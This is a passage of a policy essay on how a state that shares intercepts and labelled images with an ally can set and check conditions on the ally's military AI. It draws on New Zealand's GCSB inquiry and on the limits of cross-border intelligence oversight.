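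National rules are also internal. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring. In January 2026 the US secretary of war ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, which emphasises speed. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive in November 2024 that sets mandatory practices for all its projects involving AI, and each of its commands has since named a senior officer for responsible AI. A year after the directive, the ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which measures models against its benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

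Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states apply such commitments once they speed up procurement. A provider could still use the British pilot, because an existing test platform could also run an ally's model.

### A model clause

Take an agreement under which a provider sends an ally 200,000 labelled drone images and, for two years, a daily feed of intercepted calls. Its terms on AI might read:

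1. The recipient uses the data only to warn of attacks and to find members of the armed groups named in the annex.
2. The recipient trains, adjusts or tests a model with the data, or with the outputs of a model trained on it, only after the provider has consented in writing to that model. Silence means refusal.
3. The recipient lists every file it uses for training, with the file's digital fingerprint, the source of its label and the version of the model it trained.
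4. Before putting a new version into service, the recipient sends the provider the results of an agreed test, including how often the model wrongly flags civilians.
5. The recipient reports, within three days of learning of it, any strike in which the system played a part and civilians died or the target was wrong.
6. Every three months the provider's inspectors choose strike files and model versions, and the recipient produces them within ten days.
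7. If the recipient breaks any of these terms or refuses an inspection, the provider stops the bulk feed after 14 days, unless one of its ministers decides in writing to continue and gives the reasons to the provider's own oversight body. Warnings of attacks continue.

If the ally shared its access logs, the provider's analysts could use them to check compliance with the permitted uses. Logs record who opened an intercept but not how that person used the information. An analyst might open an intercepted call to look for signs of a rocket attack and then add the speaker to a list of targets. The term would also fail if the annex named its groups too loosely. The term works best when the ally's staff read the data on the provider's own servers, as Five Eyes staff do with some NSA databases, because the provider then holds the logs.

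The provider can easily check whether it consented to training if the ally asked, because it has the request on file. To catch an ally that trained without asking, an engineer would need access to the ally's computers and the logs of what they ran, because tests from outside give weak evidence. Even then, the ally could train on a network it never declared.

With the ally's list of training files, the same engineer could check the files' fingerprints against the provider's register. A computer can do this for 200,000 files in seconds. To catch cropped copies, the engineer would also need to compare the content of a sample of files.

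An independent laboratory that both governments trust could check the test results. It would need the model and a set of images that neither side had used for training, but not the ally's data. The number of images matters. If a model wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles, its chance of getting through $n$ test images of civilian vehicles without a mistake is

$$0.99^{n}$$

A model with a true error rate of 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 images without an error, so a clean run of 300 is good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. The laboratory would need a clean run of about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The test could mislead if the images came from a different war, or if the ally submitted one model and used another. Inspectors could reduce the second risk by comparing a fingerprint of the tested weights with the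 model on a machine in service.

A system that scores people, like the one Unit 8200 presented, is much harder to test without a set of confirmed civilians, so the provider would have to rely more on checking strikes afterwards.

Outsiders need less access to check incident reports than to check any other term. The provider can compare the reports with news coverage, hospital records and its own satellite images, then ask for the file on any strike that the ally left out. The weak point is that the ally decides whether the AI system "played a part" in a strike. A presumption that the system contributed to every strike by the units that use it would help. Separately, an ally that never visits the site may not know who died.

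Inspection needs an engineer and a lawyer who knows targeting, both with security clearances and access to strike files. They wouldn't have to read every file. If the ally broke the terms in 5 percent of its strikes, a random sample of 60 files would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation, whether the ally had carried out 1,000 strikes or 10,000. This assumes that the list of strikes is complete and the files are accurate. An officer can write after a strike that he weighed the evidence carefully even if he didn't, so inspectors should also ask for time-stamped software logs, which might show that he had the target on his screen for only 15 seconds.

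The provider's own oversight body would check the last term, and it would need only the date of the breach and the minister's letter. A minister could sign such a letter every time, as American officials kept approving arms sales to countries under investigation. The term can't prevent that, but it would make stopping the default after a breach, whereas under most agreements data keeps flowing until the provider acts to end it.

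### A foreign system in New Zealand

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), once had an agreement with several of these terms but still lost control. Horsley (2024), who investigated the case as inspector-general of intelligence, reported in *Inquiry into GCSB's hosting of a foreign capability* that the GCSB agreed in 2012 to install equipment that belonged to a foreign agency and was largely under that agency's control. The equipment selected signals that the GCSB had collected and sent them to the foreign agency, which combined them with other information to help find distant targets. GCSB staff knew from the start that the equipment could support military strikes.

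Horsley didn't name the partner. The journalist Hager wrote in a comment piece for the broadcaster RNZ that the system appeared to be an American one used in capture-or-kill operations around the world.

The written terms were good. The GCSB could refuse any tasking, meaning any instruction to look for a particular target. It was to have access to the results at any time and a full list of current and planned collection, with a review after two years and then every three years. The partner would email the GCSB about each tasking, and the GCSB would reply only if it objected.

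The system ran from 2013 until the equipment failed in 2020. Horsley found at least 45 taskings, and only one surviving record included a reason. He found no sign that anyone at the GCSB had questioned a request. Some taskings apparently took place without the agency's knowledge, and staff noticed them only because unusual amounts of data were leaving. One employee wrote that the process "should be totally invisible to us". Other staff had to ask the partner for a copy of the agreement their own agency had signed.

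Nobody audited the system or carried out the required reviews. The GCSB's senior leaders and lawyers forgot it existed, and there was no evidence that anyone had told the responsible minister. When the GCSB tried to reconstruct what had happened, the partner could supply records for only the previous two years because it had upgraded its own system.

A human rights rule failed in the same way. From 2017, the GCSB had to follow a policy on human rights risks when it shared intelligence. The partner was on an approved list, so staff could share without checking each case unless they had a "specific indication" that someone would violate human rights. Since they didn't ask what the taskings were for, they were unlikely to find one.

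Horsley could not establish whether New Zealand's signals had supported a military strike, though he thought it less likely than for other sites because of where the GCSB collects them. He found that hosting the system was lawful, because a very broad ministerial authorisation covered it, but that keeping it from the minister was improper.

These failures help explain some of the model clause's details. The clause treats silence as refusal because the GCSB's silence counted as agreement. A provider should keep its own copies of records because the partner held the records and lost them. Another agency that hosted the same system had written down who would review and approve each tasking, but the GCSB had no such procedure. A policy adopted in 2021 now requires the GCSB to name an official responsible for each foreign arrangement and to keep a central register of them. The GCSB also accepted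 all of Horsley's recommendations, including a register of systems in New Zealand that foreign partners operate.

### Why oversight stops at the border

Horsley could read the GCSB's files and interview its staff. He had no access to the partner's systems and could not discuss with the partner how the equipment worked, although the partner knew what the taskings were for.

No national overseer can see the whole of an intelligence exchange. The sending country's overseer can examine how a service collected the data and why it sent it, while the receiving country's overseer can examine what the receiving service did with it. *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), a joint statement by the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands (CTIVD), Norway and Switzerland, describes this problem. Each body had investigated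 how its own country's services exchanged data about foreign terrorist fighters, and they met regularly to compare methods.

This need not leave a gap if both overseers do their jobs well. But neither can find out whether the other does, because secrecy laws apply to overseers too. None of the five had explicit legal power to exchange data with another oversight body. They sometimes could not discuss what they all already knew, such as the contents of agreements between their services. Information that was public in one country could be confidential in another.

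Some overseers may review only data about their own citizens or residents. If an overseer with this limit covers the sending country, and the data concerns a foreigner whom the recipient then targets, possibly no overseer in either country will examine the transfer. Conditions on targeting are supposed to protect that foreigner.

The third-party rule adds another obstacle. According to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, part of a European study from about 2017, services use the rule partly so that a report passed among them isn't mistaken for independent confirmation of itself. The study also raises the question of whether a country's own oversight body counts as a third party. If it does, a foreign service can in effect decide what that body may read.

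### What the overseers have tried

Two groups of overseers now meet regularly. One, the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, brings together watchdogs from the five countries. Its original charter (Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, 2024) was not legally binding, and under it, what members could tell each other might depend on agreements between the agencies they oversee. An agency could therefore affect how much its own watchdog learned from abroad.

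When the council met in Australia in November 2024, members judged joint inspections across borders "currently infeasible", according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2025). They supported coordinated inspections, in which each body examines its own agencies and shares the results with the others.

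The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2025) reported that AI was on the agenda when its members met in London in October 2025. Australia's inspector-general described an inquiry into how the country's agencies use AI, and the British and Australian oversight bodies presented a case study on the law of sharing information overseas.

The other group grew out of the five-country project. Britain's overseer joined the five, and in December 2019 they named the group the Intelligence Oversight Working Group. Two Swedish bodies joined in 2022 and Canada's overseer in November 2025, according to the Belgian Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee's *International* (2026). Like the original Five Eyes charter, the one that the Intelligence Oversight Working Group (2025) signed that month isn't binding, and under both, how much members share may depend on what the services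 have agreed.

Cooperation between overseers has progressed slowly, partly because governments didn't want more of it. De Jonge's *Closing the gap between debate and reality*, an article from about 2013 by a member of the Dutch committee, lists a decade of appeals by European and UN bodies for closer cooperation, none of which led to a change in national law. In 2012 a researcher asked senior figures in Dutch oversight whether they wanted oversight to become international, and all said no. Overseers are also small organisations that publish in different languages and answer to national parliaments, which give them little credit for work abroad.

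Overseers also need rules to check against, and Britain's rules have gaps. Its AI directive for defence projects binds the Ministry of Defence, but it doesn't govern the projects of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which answers to the foreign secretary. Privacy International found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its other AI rules. The agencies still need authorisation for intrusive powers, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects how they use those powers. In 2025 that office told the Five Eyes council that it was working out an AI "scope of interest" to help it learn how the bodies it oversees use AI.

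A provider therefore can't rely on an ally's national AI rules in place of a condition. If Canada sent intercepts to GCHQ and GCHQ trained a model on them, the defence directive would not require anyone to test the model.

### Secrecy and opaque software

Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, gives a general reason why this kind of oversight is hard. The first box is national security secrecy, and the second, inside it, is software whose reasoning even its users can't follow. A few cleared inspectors could check secret software if its rules were simple, but military AI can be opaque too, and they may not have the skills to examine it. Secrecy also keeps out the thousands of researchers who could otherwise probe the software for faults. An earlier text by Deeks, the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, makes a similar point about foreign officials, who are less able to test such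 tools if they know little about the technology.

Deeks nevertheless sees allies as part of the remedy. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that foreign allies are likely to see some of the tools the US military is developing or using. Since the United States needs those allies, they have some power to constrain it. Her examples of peer constraints suggest that allies can use this power, but they mostly concern one person or one operation, and an ally can object to the killing of a named man without understanding any software.

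Human Rights Watch's account of opacity divides the problem into parts that a provider could address separately. Users may not know how the software reasons, what data went into it, or how its components affect each other. Classification or trade secrets may also keep the answers from them, or nobody may have written the answers down. The model clause addresses several of these problems: the list of training files covers the data, the time-stamped logs supply missing records, and inspection overcomes some of the secrecy.

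None of the terms explains how the model reasons, but the test partly makes up for this, because a laboratory can count how often a model confuses ambulances with supply trucks without knowing why. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle than opacity for a system that recognises vehicles. Opacity matters more for a system that scores people, because nobody can readily say which scores were wrong.

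### Should an ally let foreign inspectors in?

The case for inspection is that a provider relying on promises learns of a breach only if the ally reports it or a journalist finds it.

Governments will object that choosing targets in a war is among the most sensitive things a state does. An inspector in a headquarters could learn which commander the ally is hunting, which areas it can't see, and how its officers make decisions, and a provider that is friendly now may be a rival in ten years. Most states would also refuse inspections unless they could inspect the provider in return, and few large providers would let a smaller ally read their strike files.

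Supporters can reply that nobody has to accept the data, and that a state that agrees to inspection is using its sovereignty, much as it does when it lets American officials count its missiles. This is partly right, but a country under attack may have no real choice, and a strike file reveals far more than a missile's serial number. Limiting inspections to strikes at least three months old would remove much of the risk to operations, but an ally that carries out 20 strikes a day would make about 1,800 before inspectors could look at the first one.

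Protecting sources is a stronger objection. A file on one strike may contain the provider's intercept, a report from the ally's own agent and a satellite image from another country. Showing the whole file to an inspector could expose the agent and would break the third-party rule with the other country, so an ally could refuse in good faith.

As a partial answer, the five European overseers proposed in their joint statement that oversight bodies be free to share information their services had already exchanged, since "there is no need for oversight to lag behind". The ally could show the inspector the provider's intercept, which the provider already has, along with the model's version and score, the time stamps and the name of the officer who approved the strike, and withhold everything else. The inspector could then tell whether the ally had used the data for a forbidden purpose and how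 long the officer took to approve the strike, but couldn't judge whether the strike was justified without the rest of the evidence.

The ally's own overseers could also do the inspecting. Craig Forcese, a Canadian law professor, proposed a version of this called "borderless review", in which one oversight body asks its counterpart abroad to check the other end of an exchange. Forcese is now vice-chair of Canada's review agency, which belongs to both groups of overseers. The coordinated inspections that the Five Eyes bodies endorsed in 2024 come close to his idea.

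Under the model clause, the provider's overseer could send its counterpart a list of 200,000 fingerprints and ask whether any appear in the training records of the models in service. The counterpart would check the records and answer yes or no. The check would not require any foreigner to enter a headquarters, and the answer would reveal nothing about anyone's sources.

This would work for training records, but less well for strikes, because many overseers have authority over intelligence services but not over the air force that carries them out. The provider would also rely on the counterpart's independence and technical skill, and the European bodies warned that their cooperation is only as strong as its weakest link. If an ally has no independent overseer, or one that can't question the military, the provider would have to send its own inspectors or withhold the bulk data.
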